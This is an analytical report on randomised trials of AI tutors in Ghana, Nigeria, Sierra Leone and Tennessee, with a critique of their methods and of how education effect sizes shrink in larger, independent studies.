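The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests. The team assigned schools but analysed the results as if it had assigned 477 pupils individually. Pupils in a school share teachers, a head and a neighbourhood, so 43 pupils from one school give much less information than 43 from different places. In Sierra Leone, Fab AI found that 35 per cent of the variation in starting scores lay between classes. If only 10 per cent of the variation in Ghanaian pupils' progress lay between schools, the margin of error would be about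 2.3 times as large as the one the team used, and the result would no longer be clearly significant with 11 schools. One unusually good head teacher among the five Rori schools could account for part of the gain.

Missing test results add to the uncertainty. About 30 per cent of the Rori group missed the final test, compared with 20 per cent of the others, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues argue that this does not matter because they measured each pupil's progress. That argument holds only if the missing pupils would have progressed at the same rate.

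The test's questions came from the same international framework as Rori's lessons, which favoured Rori. They covered skills from grades three to five, although some pupils were in grade eight. Some older pupils had full marks at the start, so their scores could not rise and the test may have missed gains they made. The trial therefore shows most about whether Rori helps with basic arithmetic and algebra.

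Henkel and colleagues describe Rori as extra mathematics instruction. If the comparison pupils spent their study periods on other subjects, part of the gain came from an extra hour of mathematics a week. Rising Academies built Rori, ran the schools and employed one of the four researchers. An independent trial with more schools would be very valuable, though the company's involvement is no reason to reject the finding.

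### Nigeria: English after school

The Nigerian programme was a World Bank project with funding from the Mastercard Foundation. It used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4 at the time, in nine public schools in Benin City that had computer rooms. De Simone and colleagues invited all first-year senior secondary students, and about half volunteered. A lottery gave 657 of them a place in twelve 90-minute after-school sessions in June and July 2024. The other 671 got no extra teaching.

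Each session covered a topic from the English syllabus. The teacher supplied an opening prompt that told Copilot to act as a tutor, then walked around keeping students on task while they worked with it in pairs. Attendance averaged 72 per cent, or about 13 hours.

The most quoted result, 0.31 SD, comes from a test that combined English with questions about AI and basic digital skills. The programme's first session had introduced students to Copilot and warned them that it makes things up, which the comparison students had no reason to know. By subject, the effects were 0.31 SD on knowledge of AI, 0.14 on digital skills and 0.24 on English. The English effect is the one to compare with other trials, and it places the programme near the top 30 per cent of those that measured language.

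The best evidence comes from the regular end-of-term school exam. The schools set it themselves, and it covered much more than the twelve sessions, yet students with a place in the programme scored 0.21 SD higher. In earlier cases, effects on a broad test were often a quarter to a half of those on a local test, but here the two effects were almost the same. Mindspark had no effect on school exams in Rajasthan, probably because it taught below grade level, whereas the Nigerian sessions followed the same syllabus as the exam.

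Missing students are the main weakness. Only 64 per cent of students with a place and 50 per cent of comparison students took the final test. After excluding students without earlier exam scores, the main estimates use 654 of the 1,328 who entered the lottery. De Simone and colleagues checked for bias from the uneven losses in two ways. Dropping the best or worst scorers from the group with the higher response rate until the rates matched gave effects on English of 0.24 and 0.20 SD. Giving more weight to students who resembled the missing ones gave 0.19 SD in English, but reduced the school-exam effect from 0.21 to 0.13 SD. The gain remains in both checks, though neither can show how the missing students would have scored.

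The result also depends a good deal on the largest school, without which the effect on the combined test falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. More than three-quarters of the tested students were girls, and the estimated effect for boys was about zero, with wide uncertainty. As in Sierra Leone, students with higher earlier scores gained more.

### Weak lessons and extra time

The gain measured in a trial depends on what the comparison students do while the others use the AI tutor. Suppose an hour with the tutor teaches students enough to answer three more questions on a test. If it replaces an hour in which a teacher with 70 students and few textbooks would have taught them enough for one more question, the measured gain is two questions. If it replaces an hour of small-group work and practice software worth two and a half questions, the measured gain is only half a question, although the tutor taught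 the same amount. If the session runs after hours while the comparison students go home, the measured gain is all three questions.

Sierra Leone resembles the first school. The analysis plan describes large classes, limited materials and overstretched teachers. Between the two tests, the comparison students' scores rose by only 0.007 SD, although the figure is imprecise. Contractor and Reyes note that other trials, including the one at Harvard, compared AI with strong alternatives. These trials differed in too many other ways to say how much the choice of alternative explains their results, but a weaker one would be expected to make the benefit of AI look larger.

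Weak ordinary lessons also inflate claims about "years of learning". Ghahramani wrote that Sierra Leonean students gained 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in eight weeks. This divides the effect of 0.258 SD by what students in low- and middle-income countries usually learn in a year, which by these figures is only 0.15 to 0.21 SD. Divided by the 0.40 SD that American ten-year-olds gain in a year, the same effect comes to about eight months. The conversion mostly reflects how little students normally learn in a year, and does not mean that they covered a year's syllabus in two months.

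Fourteen-year-olds in Port Loko District who used Gemini still learned more mathematics by December than they would have otherwise, and nobody was offering them a better lesson. For Sierra Leone's education ministry, the ordinary lesson is the right comparison because Gemini would replace it. A district with small classes and good materials should expect a smaller gain. Printed lesson plans or more teachers might produce a larger gain for the same money, even in Sierra Leone, but the trial did not test this.

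A new programme may not help even where schooling is poor. Crawfurd, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Live Tutoring Calls Did Not Improve Learning during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that telephone tutoring produced no learning gains in Sierra Leone. The laptops in Peru's rural schools did not raise scores either. A tool has to teach something that students are ready to learn, and the small gains of the weakest students in Sierra Leone suggest that Gemini often did not.

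Extra time is a bigger concern in the Nigerian trial than in the others, because its comparison students had no sessions. De Simone and colleagues doubt that time with teachers produced the gain, because tutoring usually has little effect in large groups. Their figures give this view some support. The researchers equate 0.24 SD with 1.5 years of Nigerian schooling, or about 0.16 SD a year. At that rate, if students have three hours of English a week for 36 weeks, another 13 hours of ordinary lessons would add only about 0.02 SD.

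However, a test built around the same syllabus would be more sensitive to extra teaching than the broad tests behind that yearly figure. The sessions were also better staffed than ordinary lessons, with one tutor or monitor for every 12 students, counting reserves. A third group with the same teachers, topics and hours but no chatbot would show how much the chatbot itself contributed, and De Simone and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for future research.

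### After the trials

None of these trials tested students again months later. In Nigeria the final test took place as the sessions ended, and in Sierra Leone data collection ended five days after the last lessons. If about 65 per cent of the gains lasted into the next year, as Mindspark's did, the Sierra Leonean students would still be 0.17 SD ahead. That would be a good result for 15 hours of teaching, but the Mindspark figure comes from a much longer programme.

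De Simone and colleagues projected the Nigerian gains over a full school year. Each session attended added about 0.03 SD to the combined score, with no sign of levelling off, so they estimated that 72 sessions would add 2.2 SD. That estimate resembles Bloom's two-sigma claim and is not believable. A trial of twelve sessions cannot show what happens by the fiftieth, when students may be bored or have forgotten what they learned in the first. In Rajasthan, Mindspark's effect on mathematics grew by only about half between the first few months and the eighteenth month.

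The pilot cost about $48 a student, excluding school buildings and electricity, and the team estimated that a full year would cost $124. It also estimated that the six-week pilot would return at least $161 in future wages for every dollar spent, which assumes that the test-score gain lasts and raises wages throughout a working life. The World Bank's analysts reproduced the paper's results from the original data in December 2025, which rules out simple calculation errors but does not test these assumptions.

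Google and Fab AI are running further trials of Guided Learning in several countries and have released their teacher-training guide. Teachers in Sierra Leone asked for the programme to reach more classes and subjects, but the support around it may be harder to expand. Nine teachers in the focus groups complained about the internet or power supply, and some said the monitors had rescued their lessons. Without someone to do the monitors' job in every school, students in a national programme would get fewer hours with Gemini than those in the trial.

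## Khanmigo in Tennessee middle schools

Students use Khanmigo while working through Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, so a trial of the tutor also tests that practice. Students answer a set of questions on one skill, the site marks their answers, and those who get enough right move on to the next skill. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in 2023, after getting early access to GPT-4. The tutor appears in a chat window beside the exercise, with instructions to ask guiding questions and give hints but not answers.

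In Sierra Leone, a timetable and a monitor in each school kept students working with Gemini. American students use Khan Academy far less, a median of a few hours a year, and researchers have tried to work out what that time achieves.

### The five per cent who practise enough

Khan Academy recommends at least 30 minutes of practice a week. In 2022 three of its researchers reported that students who met this target gained 0.26 SD more in mathematics than those who did not. The data covered 180,307 students in 99 American school districts, according to Overdeck Family Foundation's *Use of MAP Accelerator Associated with Better-Than-Projected Gains in MAP Growth Scores*.

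Laurence Holt, an education adviser, pointed out in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024) that only 4.7 per cent of the students had met the target. Studies of rival programs had also reported gains for students who used the program as recommended (0.20 SD for DreamBox, 0.22 SD for i-Ready and 0.14 SD for IXL), but few students had done so. Holt compared this to a drug that 95 out of 100 patients fail to take as prescribed.

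Heavy users can gain more than their classmates even when the software does nothing, so the 0.26 SD does not establish that a district would benefit from getting more students up to 30 minutes. Suppose a district has 1,000 students and the software teaches them nothing. A hundred of them are keen on mathematics and would gain 0.30 SD more than their classmates in any year. Forty of the keen students reach 30 minutes a week, and so do ten of the other 900. The 50 heavy users gain an average of 0.24 SD more than students who are not keen, because 40 of the 50 are keen. The 950 light users include the other 60 keen students, so their average gain is about 0.02 SD above that of students who are not keen. The company can truthfully report that students who used its program as recommended gained 0.22 SD more than those who did not.

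Random assignment would solve this problem, but comparing students who had the same score at the start of the year would not, because keen students learn faster from the same starting point.

Some heavy users may also have had a well-organised teacher, since the DreamBox study found that use depended more on teachers and schools than on students' preferences. Some programs are easier for strong students to use. Holt describes a seventh-grader who clicked each answer in turn because she did not understand an instruction to "isolate the variable". In another class, few students watched the videos that explained their mistakes, because the program treated a video as a hint and took off points.

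Khan Academy accepts that the 2022 study is weaker evidence than an experiment. In *Multiple Studies Show Khan Academy Drives Learning Gains*, the organization's list of its evidence, Grimaldi puts the study in the lowest of three tiers, with the correlational studies.

### What an hour of ordinary practice adds

Eames, Brunskill and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, avoided much of this problem by studying whole classes. Using three years of records on more than 200,000 students in districts that had licensed a version of Khan Academy, they looked at whether scores were higher in years when the same teacher's classes practised more. As Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*, they measured each student's practice by the average for the rest of the class, so the student's own keenness has much less influence on the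 estimate.

A class that practised for 6.6 hours a year, or about 11 minutes a week, gained 0.031 SD more than it would have with no practice, or 0.0047 SD per hour. Gains rose roughly linearly with practice time. The projected gain at the recommended 30 minutes a week was 0.085 SD, about a third of the 0.26 SD in the 2022 study. Emma Brunskill, one of the researchers, said in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that people who hear "six hours" tend to assume that means per week.

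At 0.0047 SD an hour, a class would need about 21 hours a year, more than three times the 6.6 hours, to match Kraft's median of 0.10 SD. Those 21 hours are within the range the researchers could observe, which ran up to about 30 hours.

The estimate still relies on nothing else changing in the years when a teacher used Khan Academy more. If a school introduced the software and a better textbook together, the estimate would include the textbook's effect. The researchers checked whether reading scores also rose in those years, as they might if teaching had improved generally, and found no link. But this check would miss an improvement in mathematics teaching alone. Two of the five researchers work for Khan Academy and Brunskill sits on its research advisory board, although the small effect they found does little to promote the product.

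Higher-achieving students gained most from Khan Academy, partly because they practised more and got through more skills. When Eames and colleagues measured progress by skills mastered instead of time spent, lower- and higher-achieving students benefited more equally. Brunskill therefore advises teachers to monitor students' progress rather than their time on the platform.

### The trial in remedial lessons

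Oreopoulos and Low ran their trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 school years. Philip Oreopoulos also worked on the study by Eames and colleagues. The students were in grades six to eight, most of them below grade level. They already attended remedial mathematics sessions, scheduled daily for 25 to 40 minutes, in groups of about four to eight led by a teacher or specialist. About two-thirds came from families poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school meals, and more than a quarter had a special-education designation.

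In each of the 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy and Khanmigo in these sessions. This produced 53 groups, 28 with the program and 25 without. The main analysis included about 2,470 students. Khan Academy chose exercises to match each student's level, based on their latest score on a standardised test, Measures of Academic Progress (MAP), and teachers could adjust the choice. This resembles Mindspark's approach of teaching children at the level they have reached.

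The comparison grades kept their usual remedial lessons. For these lessons, ten of the schools combined teaching with practice software such as Waggle, IXL, Zearn and DeltaMath, four used only software, and four used no software.

Students used the program much more than is typical. Those assigned to it practised for about 30 minutes a week on average, and those still attending remedial sessions averaged 45 minutes in the second year. But 45 minutes is well under half of what a daily session could provide. Schools shortened or cancelled sessions for the usual tests, assemblies, trips and staff absences. Because Khan Academy replaced other remedial work, students in both groups spent the same time in the sessions.

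Students left the sessions when their mathematics improved, and by the last term 40 per cent of the sample had left. The researchers kept everyone who had started in the analysis. If they had dropped the students who left, and the program had helped more students improve enough to leave, the remaining Khan Academy group would have contained a larger share of those it had failed to help. Because they kept everyone, the average includes many students who were no longer getting any help from the program.

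### A small gain, mostly in the second year

The table gives the effect on MAP scores at the end of the school year. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice before the test (hours) | 5.7 | 10.8 | about 8.6 |
| Effect of assignment (SD) | 0.020 | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Range (SD) | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.17 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
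| Effect on participants (SD) | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

The second-year effect is barely statistically significant, and the average effect over both years is not significant by the usual standard. The difference between the two years is well within what chance could produce, so the true effect could have been the same in both.

The figure for participants is the effect of assignment scaled up, because assigned students were in remedial sessions for only 61 per cent of the second year. The scaling assumes that students who left the sessions kept no benefit from their earlier practice. But a student who learned fractions on Khan Academy in the autumn, left in January and still knew fractions in May would account for some of the measured gain. Oreopoulos and Low therefore treat the 0.14 SD as an upper limit if students keep some of what they learned.

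The trial may also have underestimated the benefit. The researchers assigned the program by grade, and students moved up a grade between the two years, so about a quarter of the second-year comparison group had used the program the year before. Anything they retained would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

The program may also have had a novelty effect that the average does not show. Among students observed in both years, those who first got the program in the second year gained 0.22 SD more than students who never had it, while those in their second year of the program gained 0.09 SD more. The program may have lost its appeal, but the difference could also be due to chance, or to the fact that students who still needed remedial help after a year of the program were probably the hardest to teach. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. It suggests that the better second-year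 results came from schools running the program better rather than from students getting used to it.

One more year of data may change these findings. The researchers had registered Tennessee's annual state test as a joint main outcome, and they wrote in their August 2026 paper that they will report its results for both years when they are final. The state test will be a useful check because Khan Academy uses MAP scores to choose exercises in the same four areas of mathematics that MAP covers. Although MAP was not written for the trial, the students may have practised closer to what it tests than to the mathematics their schools have to teach.

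The program also cost only $15 a student per year, but it used sessions and staff that the district was already paying for. A school without these would pay more. The research team monitored use and supported the schools, which an ordinary buyer should not expect.

### What students did with the tutor

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match every message to Khanmigo with the exercise the student was working on. Their sample covered 563 students and about 100,000 sessions, each an attempt at an exercise. In about 56,000 of these, the student made a mistake or restarted the exercise, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

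Almost all the students (96 per cent) tried writing to Khanmigo at some point. The median student, however, wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in just 17 per cent of the sessions that contained a mistake. When students started a conversation after a mistake, the median length was three messages and the average was six and a half.

The researchers sorted the messages by type, partly with another language model:

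| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's own questions, without explanation | 39.4% |
| Clicks on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help with the problem | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task messages | 9.3% |

One student asked for an essay on the history of pizza. Another wanted the answer because they saw no point in redoing a question already marked wrong.

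The students sent about 94,500 messages during exercises over the year, an average of 168 each. Only about 24 of those 168 contained a question or some reasoning, which is fewer than one a week. The median student probably sent fewer still, because a small number of students sent a lot. The short answers are harder to interpret. A student who types "48" when Khanmigo asks for the area of a rectangle may be doing as little as possible, or may be using the tutor as intended, since it teaches by asking questions.

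Until January 2026, students had to click an icon to open the chat, although buttons with suggested questions were always visible. On 29 January, Khan Academy changed the software so that the chat opened by itself soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to the tutor, either overall or after a mistake, or in how many messages they sent when they did. The largest effect on scores, 0.074 SD, came in the term that followed, but the differences between the five terms were small enough to be due to chance.

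### Could the tutor have raised the scores?

The program introduced all its parts at once, so the trial cannot show how much Khanmigo contributed. A trial could measure this by giving both groups Khan Academy and only one group Khanmigo.

The average assigned student practised for 10.8 hours in the second year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate an effect of about 0.008 SD per hour, a figure that comes from dividing the measured effect by the hours of practice. Multiplying it by 10.8 hours gives 0.085 SD, almost exactly the measured effect, but this only checks the arithmetic and is not independent evidence that the amount of practice accounts for the gain.

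A better check uses the hourly figure from Eames and colleagues, which they estimated from Khan Academy practice without the tutor. At 0.0047 SD an hour, 10.8 hours of practice would produce a gain of 0.051 SD. In the classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently, the figure was 0.0086 SD an hour, which would produce 0.093 SD. The Tennessee result lies between these two gains, so practice alone could explain it, though the AI tutor may also have contributed. If practice alone produced 0.051 SD, the remaining effect would be 0.033 SD, with the trial's uncertainty allowing a range from a loss of about 0.05 SD to a gain of just over 0.10 SD.

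In Rajasthan, an hour of Mindspark went with a similar gain, without a conversational tutor.

Oreopoulos and Low also compared students within the Khan Academy group. Each extra skill mastered per week was associated with scores 0.015 SD higher, and each extra weekly chat with Khanmigo with scores 0.006 SD higher. The association with chats disappeared among students who had mastered the same number of skills. That comparison leaves out the main way a good tutor would help, which is by getting students to master more skills. But even without adjusting for skills, the average of 1.7 chats a week corresponds to scores only 0.01 SD higher.

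The trial is therefore good evidence that supervised practice at the right level helps a little and that students seldom asked this tutor for help, but weak evidence about what Khanmigo can teach a student who uses it properly. In the same district, Oreopoulos and other colleagues ran a one-class experiment that required some students to use an AI tutor after making a mistake. These students did better on the next question, but their gain on a short test a week later was small and uncertain.

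### Two trials of an AI reading tutor

Human help might persuade students to use a tutor more. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues tested this in *Access is Not Enough* (2026) with 355 children in grades one to five, most of them from poor families, in two American districts. All the children had access to an AI reading tutor and were supposed to use it in at least two half-hour sessions a week. A lottery decided who would work alone and who would work in a small group with a human helper. The helpers were after-school programme staff in one district and middle-school students who were good at English in the other.

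Nearly half of the children assigned to work alone never used the AI tutor. On average, those working alone used it for two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, though the provider recommended 30. Children who already read better were more likely to use it, and children receiving special education were less likely.

The helpers, who did not teach reading, spent about ten minutes of each session talking with the children, then kept them working, dealt with technical trouble and ended with a few minutes of reflection. Although this left less time for the software, children with a helper used it for one more minute a week in the first district and read 71 per cent more stories. In the second district, they used it for over four more minutes a week and read 80 per cent more stories. The estimated effects on reading test scores were slightly negative in both districts,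 but could be due to chance.

The extra use, about 22 minutes over the whole study in the first district and 98 minutes in the second, was too small to make a different result likely. Because both groups had the AI tutor, the trials also did not test whether it can teach children to read. They do show that far fewer sessions can take place than are scheduled, as Cuban had found in Silicon Valley classrooms with plenty of computers. The researchers could not tell how much of the non-use was the children's choice and how much came from adults who never got them started.

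Offering students a free human tutor does not guarantee regular attendance. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, 2026) reports a trial in which university volunteers offered struggling students in Toronto weekly online help with their Khan Academy work. In the first year, only 45 per cent of those offered a tutor attended at least one session. That figure rose to 83 per cent after the team sent a simpler invitation and booked a regular weekly time for each family, but weekly attendance stayed below half. The gain on a test of the assigned topics was 0.055 SD, with a range from −0.09 to 0.20, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

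Full-time supervision produced much more use and a much larger gain in a trial in India. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) studied 83 government boarding schools in Uttar Pradesh that already had Khan Academy. Randomly chosen schools also got a person whose only job was to keep the internet working, protect the weekly practice time, supervise the students and match the exercises to lessons. Use rose from 7 to 47 minutes a week, and mathematics scores rose by almost half a standard deviation over 31 weeks.

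That is about 21 extra hours, or a gain of more than 0.02 SD per extra hour, nearly three times the Tennessee figure. Part of the difference may be that the Tennessee students' alternative to Khan Academy was small-group help or other software. The Indian supervisors also did more than add minutes. If they made the practice fit the lessons better, dividing the whole gain by the extra hours overstates the effect of each hour.

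### Khan Academy's reading of the result

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, predicted in 2023 that AI tutors would transform education. By April 2026 he was more cautious. In an interview with the education news site Chalkbeat, which appeared in the Miami Herald as *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*, he said that for many students Khanmigo had been "a non-event". He compared it to sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help, which some would do but most would not.

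Khan was more positive about the Tennessee trial itself. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan argued that 0.14 SD is the figure to remember, because it reflects students who had the program all year, and that the lower figures understate the program's value. Khan also noted that the comparison students in most schools were using other software. This makes the trial a useful guide to what a district would gain by switching products.

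But Khan misdescribes how the researchers got the 0.14 SD. Khan writes that they isolated the students who stayed in remedial sessions for the whole second year, but they scaled up the effect on everyone assigned, using the participation rate. When they restricted the analysis to students still in the sessions, the estimated gain per term was 0.039 SD, almost the same as the 0.040 SD for everyone. In that analysis, the Khan Academy group had started significantly behind, which is the bias the researchers had expected. Khan also suggests that the effect would have been larger if the students who improved had stayed, but there is no way to tell from this trial, and students are supposed to leave once they catch up.

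A district that read only Khan Academy's wider list of evidence would also expect more than some of the trials found. In that list, Grimaldi writes that the Brazilian trial found positive effects on mathematics scores "when implemented with adequate support". Ferman and colleagues found no overall gain, and only a tentative one when every child had a computer. Grimaldi also reports gains of 0.12 to 0.22 SD from a programme that coached teachers to use Khan Academy. J-PAL, summarising trials of this coaching, reports no significant average difference in Arlington across grades three to eight.

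### Would a better tutor get more use?

Defenders of AI tutoring can reasonably argue that the trial tested an early version of Khanmigo. It replied only in text, had little information about the student and usually left the student to start the conversation. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that a tutor that can speak, view the student's work or use earlier conversations might engage students more. Models are also much better than they were in 2024. Almost all the students tried Khanmigo, but they may have given up on it because it was slow or unhelpful.

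Khan Academy has been working on these faults. In one product test, it shortened the notes that the system's math checker writes for Khanmigo, which cut the average wait for a reply by three seconds across 352,000 conversations. In a follow-up, it limited the checker to reviewing the work the student had already done, without solving the rest of the problem. Khanmigo then gave away the answer half as often.

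Even if Khanmigo became better at teaching, students might still prefer a chatbot that gives them the answer. Students who want to finish an exercise quickly have a reason to avoid any tutor that makes them do the thinking, and students in Munich found ChatGPT easier to use and more helpful than the university's hint-based tutor. Khan told Chalkbeat that the trial had put a spotlight on "how much motivation matters", and motivation is harder to improve than response time.

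The strongest case for expecting more use comes from trials in which students did not have to start the conversation. Eedi opened a chat whenever a student got a question wrong, and in Sierra Leone the lesson was built around Gemini, with the teacher supplying the first prompt. Khan Academy has now redesigned its site so that Khanmigo also takes part in practice without waiting for the student. Khan said that all of Khan Academy's school district partners would use the new version in the 2026–27 school year.

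The Tennessee trial ended before the redesign reached schools, so its low figures for use may not apply to the new version. The January 2026 change gives slight reason for caution, but an open chat window still leaves the student to write first, whereas a tutor that comments on a particular mistake gives the student something to answer. A rise in messages would not settle the matter, because if Khanmigo starts every conversation, students will send more messages just to answer its questions. In Tennessee, the largest group of messages already consisted of short answers to questions like these. Khan Academy would learn more by counting how often students ask a question or explain a step, and by testing them afterwards without the tutor.

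## How much effects shrink in larger education trials

The Tennessee gain of 0.06 SD a year is much smaller than the Harvard physics result, but it is about average for a large trial. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) collected 141 randomised trials involving 1.2 million pupils, commissioned by either the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, or a US government centre that evaluates education programmes. The average effect was 0.06 SD and the median 0.03. According to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*, an effect of 0.06 SD gives a randomly chosen pupil from the programme group a 51.7 per cent chance of outscoring one from the comparison group.

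Both funders had chosen programmes that looked promising. They also required independent evaluators, analysis plans fixed in advance and publication of every result, so the average includes the failures. This makes 0.06 SD a better first guess for a new programme than the 0.25 to 0.50 SD that the wider literature usually reports.

Poor delivery in ordinary schools seems to explain only a little of that gap. The English charity's efficacy trials, in which developers were closely involved, had an average effect of only 0.05 SD. The average fell to 0.01 SD in its effectiveness trials, in which developers stepped back. Most of the gap probably has other causes, such as the tougher tests and comparison groups in these trials, or exaggerated results in the earlier studies that made the programmes look promising.

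### Small samples and local tests

Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin examined 645 studies of reading, mathematics and science programmes to find which study features go with large effects. According to the abstract in Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), effects were about twice as large in small trials as in large ones, on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests, and in published articles as in unpublished documents. In HuffPost's *Experiments*, Slavin gave average effects of 0.38 SD for studies with up to 100 pupils and 0.11 SD for those with at least 3,000.

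Selective publication alone could produce a gap that wide. A trial with 50 pupils in each group has a standard error of about 0.20 SD if it does not adjust for earlier scores, so its estimated effect must be at least about 0.39 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.10 SD, about one such trial in 14 will reach that threshold by chance. If journals published only those trials, the average published effect would be about 0.48 SD. With trials of 3,000 pupils, the same selection would give an average of about 0.11 SD. Journals publish some null results, so this is an extreme case.

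Researchers running a small trial may also deliver a programme better than anyone could in hundreds of schools, for example because its designer visits every classroom. This is called superrealisation, and it means that the programme's benefit really does fall as it grows. Neitzel, Slavin and colleagues examined the reading and mathematics studies in the What Works Clearinghouse. Even after they allowed for research design, type of programme and type of test, larger studies found smaller effects. They concluded that publication bias, stronger programmes, differences in rigour and superrealisation might each contribute, but that together these did not explain the whole pattern. Nobody yet knows how much of the shrinkage comes from bias and how much from poorer delivery.

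The trials of Cognitive Tutor also showed a gap between results on local and standardised tests. Wolf and a colleague compared the two kinds of test across 373 Clearinghouse studies and 1,553 effects, by EdCentral's count. The gap arose because the tests mostly measured different things, not because of better delivery, weaker research or different pupils. This part of the shrinkage can therefore occur even when a school delivers the programme perfectly.

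Effect sizes are also hard to compare because a standard deviation (SD) can represent different amounts of learning in different studies. *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, a 2026 working paper from the Center for Global Development, drew on 197 studies of early reading in poorer countries. One extra word read per minute corresponded to anything from 0.03 to 0.55 SD, depending on the study. Comparing averages across large collections of trials is safer than comparing two trials, but some of the difference between collections will still come from their tests and pupils.

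### Studies that developers pay for

*Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used the Clearinghouse's records to compare studies of the same programme. The average effect was 1.7 times as large when the developer had run or paid for the study. An earlier draft, described in the Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, covered 96 independent studies and 73 with developer involvement. Only 18 programmes had both kinds, so the ratio comes from a fairly small set.

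Comparing studies of the same programme rules out the possibility that developers' results are better because they test better products. Bias is the most likely reason for most of the difference. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers were more likely than independent researchers to leave disappointing results unpublished. One developer's study removed some pupils from the programme group after the lottery had assigned them to it. Some of the difference may still be real, because a company can give schools more help in its own trial than its customers will get.

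Wolf's definition covers studies in which a company hires an outside evaluator, so it would include Eedi's trials and those of Rori and Gemini. Dividing by 1.7 would reduce a company's reported effect of 0.30 SD to about 0.18 SD. This correction is crude because the ratio comes from studies of reading and mathematics programmes that mostly predate AI tutors. It also shouldn't apply equally to every company, since Eedi published a result showing no clear gain from its own tutor.

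### Human tutoring as programmes grow

Human tutoring is the model for AI tutors. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) pooled 265 randomised trials of human tutoring, one to one or in small groups. The average effect was 0.42 SD, but effects were much smaller in larger programmes.

| Pupils offered tutoring | Average effect (SD) | Share of US public school pupils in districts likely to need a programme this size |
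|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 | 8% |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 | 15% |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 | 76% |

The last column assumes that a district tutors 28 per cent of its pupils, the usual share in districts that offer intensive tutoring. On that assumption, 59 per cent of the trials tested programmes of a size that would suit districts that together enrol 1 per cent of pupils.

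Among American programmes judged on standardised tests, the estimated effect was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for larger ones. Both are well above Kraft's median for education programmes, though the second is imprecise because only nine trials in the whole collection were that large. Recent studies of large programmes, most of them without random assignment, found smaller effects. In eight American districts that tutored or taught more than 12,000 pupils in small groups in 2022–23, the estimates were 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, and chance could explain both. Britain's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English, but had no measurable effect on pupils aged 14 to 16. THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) reports 0.06 to 0.09 SD from a study of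 17,000 pupils by the University of Chicago and the research organisation MDRC.

Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence of bias in the small trials. The results did not show the asymmetry expected if unsuccessful trials were missing, and few fell suspiciously just inside the threshold for statistical significance. But effects averaged 0.45 SD in peer-reviewed articles, compared with 0.22 SD in other reports, which also tended to be newer.

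Most tutoring programmes choose low-scoring pupils, which probably inflates the small trials' effects too, as it did in the Chicago tutoring trial. If a programme takes only pupils from the bottom half of the country, and earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8, the spread of its pupils' later scores will be about 77 per cent of the national spread. A gain of 0.20 national SD will then look like 0.26 SD. If small programmes choose pupils from a narrower range of scores than large ones do, their effects will look larger even when the tutoring is equally good.

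Large programmes also offered fewer hours of tutoring, an average of 27 in those with more than 1,000 pupils against 39 in those with 100 to 399. They were less likely to tutor pupils individually, and they served fewer pupils who were learning English or in special education, who may have had more to gain. When Kraft and colleagues allowed for all the features they had recorded, including the type of test and the decade as well as hours and group size, the link between size and effect weakened by about 30 per cent. Planned changes to the tutoring therefore explain less than a third of the decline. How well schools carried out the plan could account for much of the rest, but few trials measured it.

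Some evidence suggests that effects shrink less when programmes are delivered well. One group of programmes had all the recommended features: tutoring in person at school, during the school day, with a set curriculum, no more than three pupils per tutor, at least three sessions a week and at least 15 hours in total. In this group, the average effect was 18 per cent smaller in programmes with 100 to 399 pupils than in the smallest programmes, compared with 42 per cent smaller across all programmes. The difference narrowed in the next size band, where the reductions were 44 and 54 per cent. In Nashville, tutoring more than 4,000 pupils raised reading scores by 0.09 SD and did not raise mathematics scores. Low attendance and staff shortages can't explain that result, because the schools found enough tutors among their own teachers and pupils attended often.

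### Meta-analyses of ChatGPT in education

Most research on AI in education is still at the stage where older programmes reported their largest effects. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education, each averaging results from many studies, found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech Community College in Indiana, audited 14 of them, which other papers had cited more than 3,000 times. He found serious conceptual and statistical errors, including impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. A Nature journal has retracted one meta-analysis after two Norwegian scholars complained.

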